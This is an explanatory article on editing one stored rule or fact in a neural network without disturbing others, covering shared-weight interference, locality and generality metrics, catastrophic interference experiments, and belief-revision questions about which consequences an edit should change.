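# Editing One Stored Rule in a Neural Network Without Disturbing the Others

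## Stored rules, shared weights and the problem of interference

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means making a small change to a trained neural network so that it behaves differently on a narrow set of inputs and as before on everything else. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. These networks store what they have learned in a shared set of numbers, called weights, so a change that corrects one item often alters others.

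Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, give a hypothetical medical example of an error that an editor might want to correct. A language model may have learned, correctly, that if a patient has a brain aneurysm, a CT scan will show bleeding or swelling. Given a scan without bleeding, it may still conclude that the patient has no aneurysm. That doesn't follow, since the aneurysm could have shown up as swelling. If A stands for the aneurysm, B for bleeding and C for swelling, the premise is "A implies B or A implies C", which in ordinary logic is equivalent to "A implies B-or-C". The model's mistake is to infer "not A" from "not B".

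This is awkward to correct because a nearly identical step is valid. If the premise is "A implies B", then "not B" establishes "not A". This inference is called modus tollens, and a doctor uses it when a negative test rules out a disease that would have turned the test positive. The bad inference differs only in the extra "or C" in its premise. A crude correction that makes the model reluctant to conclude "not A" whenever it meets "not B" would remove both inferences. It would probably also damage a second valid inference, which uses the original premise to rule out an aneurysm when the scan shows neither bleeding nor swelling.

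### Rules, facts and edits

Here, a rule is a relation that holds over many cases, such as an inference pattern, a formula or a legal provision. A fact is a single combination of subject, relation and object. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the example of the Space Needle (subject), its location (relation) and Seattle (object). An edit is a deliberate change to a trained network, meant to alter one rule or fact without changing the others.

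Lei and colleagues define a rule exactly for inference patterns. A pattern consists of some premises and a goal, written with placeholders that have no meaning of their own. Filling in the placeholders produces a concrete case. The task is to label the goal: TRUE if the premises entail it, FALSE if they entail its negation, and N/A if they do neither. In the opening case, the goal is A and the right label is N/A, but the faulty model answers FALSE, which would be right under modus tollens. Because the label depends only on the pattern, it stays the same whether the case is about aneurysms or burglar alarms.

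Formulas are harder to edit than single facts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, treat a mathematical or physical rule as something a model stores in three forms: a symbolic formula, a description in words and numerical instances. One of their test edits replaces the geometric mean of two numbers, √(a×b), with the deliberately false √(a+b). After the edit, the model must write the new formula, describe it as the square root of a sum, and answer 5 for 16 and 9, where the true rule gives 12. It must also apply the new rule to every other pair of numbers, and an edit request can't list them all. Replacing "Seattle" with another city doesn't require this, although changing even a single fact has consequences beyond that fact.

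### Where a language model keeps what it has learned

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, called vectors. A weight is one of the multipliers in that calculation. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts until the outputs fit the training examples. The weights then stay fixed until somebody changes them. Most weights are arranged in rectangular tables, called matrices. A weight matrix turns one vector into another, and each number in the new vector is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the old one.

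The usual design for a language model is the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the hidden state, for each token. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds two contributions to every hidden state:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. In the aneurysm prompt, it lets the calculation at the end of the question use the earlier words "no bleeding". The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, then processes each token's vector separately, using two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first matrix widens the vector, typically to four times its length (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). The non-linear function then acts on each number in the widened vector;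 the simplest version sets negative numbers to zero. The second matrix brings the result back to the original length. Without the non-linear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single one. The entries of the widened vector are the block's neurons, and the non-linear function lets different inputs switch on different neurons.

A transformer's feed-forward block typically has about twice as many weights as the attention part of the same layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined a 16-layer model whose hidden state has 1,024 numbers and whose widened vector has 4,096. Each feed-forward block in that model therefore has 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 8.4 million, compared with about 4.2 million in the attention part.

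Many editing methods treat the second matrix as a memory. The vector that enters it is the key, the vector it returns is the value, and editing a fact means making the matrix return a different value for the same key. *SUIT* (2025) describes the key as encoding the subject, and the value as encoding the relation and the object. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the key would encode the Space Needle and the value would encode being in Seattle. Because the same matrix produces the value for every key, changing the value for one key can also change the values for similar keys.

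The terms "key" and "value" have two other uses that can cause confusion. Attention has its own keys and values, which are unrelated to the ones described here. Geva and colleagues apply the terms to individual neurons. In their usage, a key is a single row of the first matrix, which detects a pattern in the input, and a value is the vector that the neuron contributes to the output.

The memory picture suits facts better than inference patterns. A prompt about the Space Needle contains its name, which gives an editor an obvious place to read off a key. The aneurysm error has no name common to all its instances, which may concern scans, pumps or contracts. These instances presumably give the matrix quite different keys, so an edit based on one instance's key could easily miss the others.

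### A rule base has lines to delete

Suppose the faulty inference were in a diagnostic program that works from a written list of rules. An editor would find the line "if the scan shows no bleeding, conclude that there is no aneurysm" and delete it. The line for modus tollens would remain unchanged, and anyone could confirm this by comparing the two versions of the file.

A trained network has no such line. Neural networks are "trained on data, not programmed to follow rules", according to *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, an article by the AI company Anthropic, and each training step updates millions or billions of weights. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of small corrective steps, can be rewritten as a function of the training examples, because its matrix is the starting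 matrix plus the accumulated corrections from all of them. A given weight therefore reflects text about aneurysms, text about alarms and a great deal of text unrelated to either.

The sharing is also visible when the network runs. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer (roughly 400 to 2,000), and the layer's output is the sum of their contributions.

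Shared weights still have structure. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that concepts need not line up with single neurons, but show that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a network's activity into more readable parts. However, a neuron with one clear function can still serve many rules. If a neuron responded to negation, for example, the faulty aneurysm inference would depend on it, and so would modus tollens and the processing of any sentence containing "not". Weakening that neuron's output to suppress the faulty inference would affect all of them.

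### Logical coupling and parameter coupling

Some relations should change along with the edited one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that a person's siblings are the other children of that person's mother, so an edit that changes the mother should also change the siblings. This is logical coupling, in which the content of an edit implies a further change. The relations that must change as a result are entailed relations. Adding a sibling, however, gives no reason to change who the mother is.

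The rule in the opening case, "no bleeding, therefore no aneurysm", is logically equivalent to "aneurysm, therefore bleeding", though this is easy to overlook. If the edited model no longer applies the first form but still predicts bleeding for every aneurysm, the edit has not fully removed the error.

Two relations have parameter coupling when the network computes both with some of the same weights, so that changing the weights for one also changes the other, whether or not their meanings are related. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to a political fact that alters a model's answer about an unrelated piece of music. If correcting the aneurysm inference damages modus tollens, that is also parameter coupling, because the correction gives no reason to doubt modus tollens. The unwanted change is called interference. Cohen and colleagues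 use "ripple effect" for the changes that an edit implies, while Baser and colleagues use it for the unintended ones.

Either kind of coupling can occur without the other. A relation entailed by the edited one may depend on different weights, and then it fails to change when it should. It also isn't always obvious which kind of coupling an observed change reflects. In *Editing the Mind of Giants*, Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) consider an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to London, and count it as an unintended effect if the model then becomes more likely to produce words such as "Big Ben" when the Louvre comes up. That seems debatable, since a person who believed the Louvre was in London might well mention Big Ben too.

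An edit made on the aneurysm case reaches the pump case only if the network handles both with some of the same weights, so reducing sharing everywhere could keep an edit from reaching other cases of the same rule. An editor needs plenty of sharing between cases of one rule and little between different rules. Lei and colleagues test this condition on inference patterns.

### Efficacy, generality and locality

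Researchers judge an edit mainly by three measures, each a percentage of test questions. The table applies them to the opening case.

| Premises | Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aneurysm causes bleeding or swelling on the scan. The scan shows no bleeding. | Is there an aneurysm? | N/A | Efficacy |
| The same premises in other words | Is there an aneurysm? | N/A | Generality over rewordings |
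| If the pump fails, the alarm sounds or the light turns red. The alarm is silent. | Has the pump failed? | N/A | Generality over cases of the rule |
| If the pump fails, the alarm sounds. The alarm is silent. | Has the pump failed? | FALSE | Locality |
| An aneurysm causes bleeding or swelling on the scan. The scan shows neither. | Is there an aneurysm? | FALSE | Locality |

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer on the edited prompt itself. Papers also call it reliability or edit success.

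Generality is how often the edit carries over beyond that prompt, but authors use the term differently. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) applies it to rewordings, so a model that names Claudia Sheinbaum when asked for the president of Mexico should also name her when asked who currently leads the country. Lei and colleagues require the edit to reach every case of the same inference pattern, in any subject area. This requirement is much harder to meet, and high generality over rewordings is weak evidence that an edit meets it.

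Locality, or specificity, is how well an edit preserves behaviour outside its intended scope. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define it as the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer was correct. Lei and colleagues' requirement protects only answers that were correct before the edit. If an edit happens to fix an unrelated inference that the model used to get wrong, the change counts as a failure of locality under Yao, Wang and colleagues' definition but not under Lei and colleagues' requirement.

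An average locality score can also hide the damage that matters most. Suppose a test has 200 out-of-scope questions, 10 of them on modus tollens. If the edit flips only those 10 answers, locality is still 95%, but the model has lost the inference the editor set out to protect.

High efficacy does not guarantee the other two. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. An edit request specifies the model's output on the text of the request, and many models, possibly infinitely many, satisfy it equally well. One might answer N/A to the aneurysm question and handle pumps and modus tollens correctly, while another might answer N/A to everything. Which one the editor ends up with depends on the original network and the built-in tendencies of the editing method.

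### Why people edit instead of retraining

The most common reason to edit a model is to avoid the computation needed to train a new one. Facts go out of date and errors come to light long after training has finished, and Yao and colleagues present editing as a way to respond without retraining. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, takes less computation, but Hsueh and colleagues still count it as resource-intensive and add that it may degrade the model's performance. Another alternative is to leave the weights alone and supply the correct information with each question, but Baser and colleagues note that this fails when the model misreads the supplied text or when the text is wrong.

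Developers usually improve a model's reasoning by training it on large collections of problems, as if reasoning were one general skill. Lei and colleagues object that this spends annotation and computing time on patterns the model already handles well, and may still miss the one it gets wrong. A hospital whose model makes the aneurysm error needs that inference corrected rather than general training in logic.

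How much effort editing saves depends on locality. If an editor can trust that nothing else has changed, modifying a few matrices takes much less effort than retraining. Otherwise, someone has to retest the rest of the model's behaviour after each edit, which takes up much of the effort saved.

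## Retraining on the one relation, and why it damages the rest

The simplest way to correct one relation is to train the network on that relation alone until it gives the new answer. Researchers who edit language models still use a version of this, fine-tuning on the edit request, as a baseline for other methods. Nobody can list everything a language model has stored, so the damage to other relations is easier to see in small networks from the 1980s and 1990s, where an experimenter can test every stored item after each step of training. The designers of some of these networks calculated the weights from written rules instead of training them, so they knew how much each rule contributed to each weight.

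### Rules compiled into weights

*Logic Programming in Neural Networks* (Wan Abdullah, 1996) describes how to write a logic program into a Hopfield network, a set of connected units that are each either +1 (true) or −1 (false). Each unit repeatedly adds up the weighted signals from the others and takes the sign of the total. These updates lower a quantity called the energy until it reaches a minimum. If the energy counts violated rules, the network tends to settle on truth values that violate few or none of them.

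His example has three rules, or clauses: "A if B and C", "D if B", and the bare fact "C". The second clause fails only when B is true and D is false. Writing S for the state of a unit, the expression ¼(1 − S_D)(1 + S_B) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other three. Multiplied out, it is

¼ (1 + S_B − S_D − S_B S_D)

In the energy formula, a connection of weight J between B and D contributes −J S_B S_D, and a weight J belonging to B alone contributes −J S_B. Matching the terms gives +1/4 for the connection, +1/4 for D alone and −1/4 for B alone. The other clauses work the same way, and each weight in the finished network is the sum of the clauses' contributions. Sathasivam and Wan Abdullah (2008), in *Logic Learning in Hopfield Networks*, list them all:

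| Weight | A if B and C | D if B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| A with B | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| A with C | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| B with C | −1/8 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |
| B with D | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A alone | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| B alone | −1/8 | −1/4 | 0 | −3/8 |
| C alone | −1/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| D alone | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

To delete "D if B", an editor subtracts its column. The weight of B alone goes from −3/8 to −1/8 and two other weights go to zero, leaving exactly the network that the remaining two clauses would have produced. Wan Abdullah points out that adding a clause means adding its values to the weights, and deleting it means subtracting the same values. Two clauses share the weight of B, but this parameter coupling does no harm as long as the editor knows how much each clause contributed to it.

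Suppose the editor knew only the total weights and set all three weights used by "D if B" to zero. This is correct for two of them, but the weight of B should have become −1/8, the contribution from "A if B and C". The remaining rules allow B to be either true or false. If states that violate no rule had energy 0 before, the state with A, B and C all true now has energy −1/8, and the permitted states with B false have energy +1/8. The network now favors states where B is true, although no rule supports this.

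### Training loses the record

A Hopfield network can also learn clauses from examples. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when its two units have the same state and weakens it when they differ. When the examples obey "D if B", B is never true while D is false. B and D agree in two of the three remaining combinations and differ in one, so the connection ends up positive, as in the compiled network, if the three are equally common. Wan Abdullah argues that, with suitable learning rates, learning from such examples is equivalent to writing the clauses in by hand.

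The learned and compiled networks are equivalent in their solutions more than in their individual weights. Sathasivam and Wan Abdullah say that interference and redundancy can make the learned weights differ from the compiled ones, so they compared the states the networks settled in. In their simulations, the two kinds of network settled in equally good states every time.

Learned weights can differ from compiled ones. The three clauses permit five combinations of truth values for A, B, C and D. Training a network once on each, with a learning rate of 1 for pairs, brings both the A–B and B–D connections to 1, whereas in the compiled network one is half the other. The C–D connection also ends up at 1, although no clause contains both C and D. No rescaling turns one set of weights into the other, so subtracting the compiled column for "D if B" would not remove that clause cleanly from the learned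 network.

Towell and Shavlik's system KBANN, described in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, compiles rules into a network and then trains it further. A unit's output is close to 1 when its weighted inputs exceed a threshold and close to 0 when they fall short. For the rule "A if B, C and D, and not E", the links from B, C and D get a weight of 4, the link from E gets −4, and the threshold is 10. When the conditions hold, the total is 12 − 10 = 2 and the output is about 0.88. If one condition fails, the total is −2 and the output is about 0.12. Two rules with the same conclusion get separate units, because in a shared unit some conditions of one rule could combine with some of the other's to trigger the conclusion. Until the network is trained further, an editor can delete one of those rules by removing its unit.

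KBANN then adds links of weight zero between neighbouring layers, perturbs all the weights slightly, and trains the network by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. One test was to recognise promoters, the DNA sequences that precede genes. The original rules identified none of the 53 promoters in a set of 106 sequences, but after training, the network classified new sequences better than the other learning systems in the comparison.

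But the written rules no longer describe the trained network. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) presents a separate method for recovering new ones. An exhaustive search would examine every subset of a unit's incoming links to find those strong enough to switch it on, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra link. Towell and Shavlik's faster method groups links of similar weight and produces rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". Both methods give approximate results, because many weak links that appear in no extracted rule can together change an answer. Both also assume each unit still represents roughly what it did before training. Towell and Shavlik found this usually true of their own networks, but they cite earlier work suggesting that it may not hold in general.

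Opitz and Shavlik report in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that when the original set lacks some rules, training can also corrupt the others, including correct ones. Presumably the network has to fit the examples that the rules don't explain using units that already serve other rules. Opitz and Shavlik's remedy was to add units.

### The addition experiment

KBANN at least trains on examples of the whole task. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen tested the effect of training on only the new material, and called the result catastrophic interference. They taught a small network the 17 addition problems that involve a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 problems that involve a two.

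The network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five rounds of training on the twos. It was 1% after ten rounds and 0% by the fifteenth.

The new facts, such as 2 + 3 = 5, did not contradict old ones such as 1 + 3 = 4. The problems 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 even belonged to both sets, with the same answers, yet the network's responses to them still deteriorated in the first rounds. The damage came from the training procedure, in which each step moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error on the current examples. The other problems from the old set were no longer among those examples, so their errors had no influence on the weights, however large they became.

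A second experiment, recounted in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995), used word pairs so that the network could be compared with people. The network learned a list of pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". An extra input indicated which list to use, so the network could in principle learn both answers. People who learn two such lists still recall more than half of the first after mastering the second. The network lost practically all of the first list before it got any item on the second list right.

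McCloskey and Cohen tried to reduce the damage by changing the number of hidden units (those between input and output) and the learning rate, by training longer on the first list, and by freezing some of the weights. None of these worked well enough. When they trained the network on both lists at once, it learned both easily, so it had enough capacity to store them.

A score of zero may overstate the loss, however. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network could often relearn the old items very quickly, which suggests that much of the old structure had survived. Later work found cases where it had not. Even where it survives, an edited model that is in use gives wrong answers until someone retrains it.

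### The penguin experiment

McClelland and colleagues ran a test closer to editing, because the new material was a single exception to what the network had already learned. They used a network designed by David Rumelhart that answers questions about living things. Its items are two trees (pine and oak), two flowers (rose and daisy), two birds (robin and canary), two fish (salmon and sunfish), and general categories such as "bird" and "animal". Each question combines an item with one of four relations: "isa" (what kind of thing it is), "is", "can" and "has". For "robin can", the correct outputs are "grow", "move" and "fly".

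Each item has its own input unit, which feeds a layer of eight representation units. Another hidden layer combines their activity with the chosen relation and drives the outputs. After 500 passes through the training set, similar items had similar patterns in the representation layer. The two birds were close together, the fish were nearby, and the plants were far from both.

This sharing is useful. In another test, the experimenters taught the network only what kind of thing a sparrow is, mixing this example with the old ones. The network gave the sparrow a pattern like those of the robin and the canary, and then correctly answered questions about the sparrow's other properties wherever those two birds were alike.

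The penguin was harder, because it is a bird that can swim but not fly. In focused training, the experimenters trained the network only on the new facts about the penguin, over and over. In interleaved training, they added these facts to the original training set and continued training on everything mixed together. The learning rate was the same in both.

The network learned about the penguin much faster with focused training than with interleaved training. But it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they could swim and could not fly. Its answers for the birds got much worse, mainly on the outputs where they differ from the penguin. Its answers for the fish improved slightly, since fish can do exactly what the penguin can. The interference was somewhat milder than in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, but far greater than with interleaved training.

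Training the network on a true statement about penguins therefore weakened its knowledge that robins can fly, even though the two facts don't contradict each other. The edit also slightly improved the results for fish, which is harmless but affects the measurement. McClelland and colleagues report interference as an average over all the questions about what things can do, so the gains for fish partly offset the losses for birds, and the average understates the damage to birds.

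The damage arises in the connections after the representation layer, which all items share. McClelland (2013) explains in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* that the connections from an item's input unit to that layer belong to that item alone, so changing them cannot affect the others. When training changes the shared connections so that a bird-like pattern produces "swim" instead of "fly", the change also affects the robin and the canary, whose patterns are similar.

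### Why mixing in the old items works, and what it costs

Interleaving mixes the old items with the new one, so training reduces the error on all of them. If a step for the penguin weakens "fly" for birds in general, the next robin or canary example produces an error, and training on it pushes the shared weights back. Over many passes the conflicting changes cancel, while changes that suit all the examples accumulate. The network gradually forms a pattern for the penguin that is distinct enough to support different answers from those for other birds. In the experiment, the network eventually learned what the penguin can do, with at most slight interference to what it already knew.

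The main drawback of interleaving is that it takes longer. In McClelland's later version of the experiment, a focused pass consists of two examples about the new animal, while an interleaved pass also includes the 32 original examples, so it takes 17 times as many presentations. The network also learns less from each exposure to the penguin, because training on the old items undoes part of the change. McClelland and colleagues give two reasons why raising the learning rate is not a safe way to speed this up. First, a large step reflects the latest example too strongly, when it should reflect the whole set. Second, the best change for one weight depends on the values of the others, so large simultaneous changes can undermine each other.

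Interleaving also requires the old examples, or a good sample of them. Someone correcting one inference in a language model may not have its training data, and repeating much of the training would defeat the purpose of editing. In 1995, Robins proposed a partial solution called pseudo-rehearsal. Before teaching the new item, the experimenter feeds the network artificial inputs and records its outputs, then uses these pairs in place of the missing examples. How well this protects a given rule presumably depends on whether the artificial inputs make the network use that rule.

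Another approach is to make the items' internal patterns overlap less, so that changing one hardly affects the others. Several researchers reduced interference this way in the early 1990s. McClelland and colleagues accept that completely separate patterns would make interleaving unnecessary, but object that they would also prevent the network from using what items have in common. A network that stored each bird separately would not confuse robins with penguins, but it would also have had no basis for its correct answers about the sparrow.

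### New information that fits

The 1995 paper used a network to illustrate learning in the brain, and concluded that learning new information rapidly causes catastrophic interference. Later experiments on rats cast doubt on this as a general claim about the brain. Rats that had slowly learned where to find several flavours of food in an arena learned two new flavours and their places in a single session, apparently without losing the old ones.

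McClelland returned to Rumelhart's network and compared the penguin with two animals that fit the patterns the network had already learned. The trout swims like other fish, and the cardinal flies like other birds. Under focused training, the network learned both rapidly and with little interference. Learning the penguin again took many more presentations and considerably damaged what the network had learned before. The 1995 result therefore depended on choosing an animal that broke the existing pattern, which the earlier paper had mentioned but not explored.

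McClelland ran a second simulation to investigate why learning is faster when the information fits. It compared the trout and the cardinal, trained alongside some familiar animals, with three invented items that mixed incompatible properties. One was both a plant and a fish, and could sing. Over five passes, the average error on the decisive outputs fell from 0.81 to 0.47 for the trout and cardinal, but only from 0.862 to about 0.825 for the invented items. McClelland also divided the net change in the weights leading into the representation layer by the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. A ratio of 1 means that every change was in the same direction. The ratio was 0.93 when the new animal fitted and 0.27 for the invented items, whose training steps largely cancelled each other.

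In the most useful test for editing, McClelland froze every connection except those from the new item's own input unit. After 20 passes, every output for the trout was closer to the right value than to the wrong one, and the cardinal gave similar results. The penguin and the invented items failed to reach this standard even after 100 passes. To learn the trout, the network needs little more than a link to the pattern it already uses for fish. No existing pattern produces the combination of answers that the penguin requires, so the shared weights have to change.

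Even for the trout, some change to the shared weights speeds up learning but makes similar animals slightly more trout-like. Interleaving removes most of that effect but slows the learning. An earlier workshop summary, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, describes a related idea from Hetherington, who first trained a network on many items of the same type as those it would later learn in sequence. This pretraining makes the network more likely to already have suitable patterns for a new item.

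These results narrow the warning against training on one relation alone, but probably not by much for someone correcting an error. The trout and the cardinal were additions, each with an unused input unit, so the network had no old answer to replace, as it would in a correction. The damage also depends on whether the new information fits the network's internal patterns, which it can fail to do even when it is logically compatible with the old information. The twos were compatible with the ones, but learning them still erased the ones.

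The aneurysm correction from the opening case looks more like the penguin example than the trout example. The faulty inference closely resembles modus tollens but needs a different answer, so training on it alone would probably weaken modus tollens too. This prediction is extrapolated from a network of about 70 units, and a language model may represent the extra "or C" distinctly enough to keep the two inferences separate.

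## Deciding which relations an edit should change and which it should leave alone

In the penguin experiment, the researchers knew the right answer to every question they could ask the network, so they could tell interference from changes that should happen. Nobody has such an answer key for a language model. The editor has to write one, at least for the relations near the edit, before anyone can judge whether the edit worked. Sometimes logic or facts about the world determine the answers. In other cases, several sets of answers are compatible with the edit, and someone has to choose among them.

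### Writing down the scope

A full description of an edit's scope includes the target with its new answer, other wordings of the target, the entailed relations with their new answers, and the relations to keep. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents the target as (s, r, o → o*), meaning that for subject s and relation r, the object changes from o to o*. It attaches two sets of facts to the target, one in which each fact has its own new object and one in which each fact keeps its old object.

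For the aneurysm error, we can fill in these lists by logic alone. This is harder for an edited fact, because its consequences depend on other facts. Cohen and colleagues use the example of an edit that falsely adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince, and they sort the questions an editor should ask afterwards into six categories.

| Category | Question after the edit | Right answer |
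|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince (new) |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
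| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | As before |

The first row tests the inverse of the edited fact, since being a sibling works in both directions. The two kinds of compositionality chain the edited fact to another one. In the profession question, the chain runs from Prince through the new sibling to that sibling's job. In the record-label question, it starts at the label, which isn't part of the edit, and reaches Prince as the label's founder. Aliasing is close to a rewording of the edited fact. The last two rows test facts the edit should leave unchanged, and preservation applies only when a relation can have several right answers at once.

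To produce such questions in bulk, Cohen and colleagues took 54 relations from the database Wikidata. For each one, they wrote down by hand which other relations depend on it, with a rule for working out the new answers. They included only facts within two steps of the edit, because the list of affected facts can grow very long. An edit that moved Rome to France, for example, would also change the Colosseum's country, the language people speak in Rome and much else.

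They then tested several editing methods. ROME, from Meng and colleagues' work on factual associations, changes one feed-forward matrix so that the subject's key returns a new value. MEMIT extends this to many facts and several layers, and MEND uses a second network trained to turn a fine-tuning step into a more local change. The test counted only successful edits and questions the model answered correctly beforehand. The edited models handled aliases well, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. On logical generalization, ROME scored 53.8% when it edited randomly chosen facts in GPT-J, but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more connections to other facts.

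The results for facts that should have stayed the same were also poor. On average across the benchmark, GPT-2 kept only 34% to 39% of its correct answers about the edited subject's other relations, depending on the method. Huang and colleagues found much the same on GPT-J with five methods, most of them newer. On average, an edit updated 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and broke 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. Breakage was more common when the key of a fact that should have stayed the same was similar to the edited fact's key. Updating worked best at moderate similarity and could get worse when the keys were very close but the facts needed different answers.

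These weaknesses have persisted. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to pass an edit on to the facts it entails, still calls logical generalization the most challenging category. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the same benchmark to a different type of language model and found logical generalization of 33% in one model and 50% in another, even among successful edits.

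The list of relations to keep is in principle everything else the model has learned, so an editor has to take a sample. Facts about the same subject are obvious candidates, but Baser and colleagues show how to find less obvious ones before editing. For each fact, they record the model's hidden state at the end of the subject's name in one middle layer, then compare two facts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). Across three models and five editing methods, this score had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with how far editing one fact shifted the output for the other. They chose pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which probably makes the correlation higher than it would be for random pairs. Still, the method takes little compute and can add facts to the list that nobody would think of from their meaning.

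### When the edit does not settle its own consequences

An edit that makes Carminowe Prince's sibling may or may not change who Prince's mother is. Cohen and colleagues generate questions using rules such as "a sibling's mother is also one's own mother", which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother. But the edit is also compatible with keeping Prince's mother and assigning her to Carminowe, or with keeping both mothers and concluding that the two men are half-brothers.

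Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into its existing beliefs. The problem arises in model editing because researchers usually want an edited model to stay logically consistent. The classical treatment is the AGM theory (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985). *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that this theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. Removing a belief may mean removing others too, because the remaining ones could still imply it. Adding a belief that conflicts with the set means adjusting the set to restore consistency. The usual advice is to give up whatever has the least explanatory and informational value, but Hase and colleagues point out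 that no single theory of how to choose has won acceptance.

Consistency alone isn't enough to decide which relations an edit should change. Suppose a model gives the answers "the Space Needle is in the United States" and "London is in the United Kingdom", and an editor inserts "the Space Needle is in London". Neither old sentence contradicts the new one on its own, but the three can't all be true. Changing the country of either the Space Needle or London would restore consistency. Almost everyone would change the Space Needle's country, because changing London's would contradict far more of what we know. That preference comes from background knowledge that the edit doesn't contain.

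Background knowledge doesn't always settle what else an edit should change. Hase and colleagues ask what should follow if a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, so it is unclear what probability the edited model should give to Obama being American. Negative edits often have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in many other places. More extreme edits, such as the claim that the moon is made of cheese, have too many consequences to list.

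Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) formalize the gap in *EVEDIT*. They define the deduction anchor K as the old knowledge that an editor holds fixed. The editing boundary is everything that follows from K together with the edit E, written B(K ∪ E), where B(·) is the set of all logical consequences. Any old sentence that contradicts the boundary must be discarded.

They argue that earlier work made one of two assumptions about the anchor, and that neither works. The first is that the anchor is empty. In that case, the Space Needle edit implies only rewordings of itself, both old sentences survive, and the model contradicts itself. The second is that the anchor contains every old sentence that the edit doesn't contradict on its own. Both old sentences pass that test, so the anchor itself contains the contradiction.

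In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, but Liu and colleagues expected a contradiction to make a language model less certain. They placed statements of the form "A is near B", where A and B were cities in different countries, before a question about which country A is in. The probability of the model's top answer fell, apparently by more in models that reason better. The statements were in the prompt and the weights stayed fixed, so the uncertainty came from the content of the edit and not from damage to the network.

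A false formula raises the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues' test edit redefines the geometric mean of a and b as √(a+b), so the mean of 8 and 8 becomes 4 and the mean of 1 and 1 becomes about 1.41. These results contradict two theorems the model may have learned, that the mean of two equal numbers is that number and that the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. It is unclear whether the model should drop these theorems or keep them for √(a×b) and treat "geometric mean" as a new name for an unrelated function. An editor could check the new formula in words, symbols and numerical cases without finding out which the model had done.

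### Replies to the belief-revision argument

Editing only to correct errors avoids much of the problem. If a model has the wrong capital for a country, the right consequences are whatever is actually true, and an editor can look them up. Correcting errors covers a large part of what people want editing for, but Hase and colleagues complain that nearly all evaluations turn true answers into false ones instead. They also cite earlier evidence that inserting falsehoods is easier than fixing mistakes.

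Even true updates can have consequences that are only probable. If biologists discover that a new species is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. To get exact answers, Hase and colleagues generated an artificial world from Wikidata and set the dependencies themselves. For example, they made a person's likely occupation depend on where the person studied. They trained a language model with 83 million weights on sentences about this world, and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities from evidence, to the same data. The Bayesian model gave the correct probabilities after each edit.

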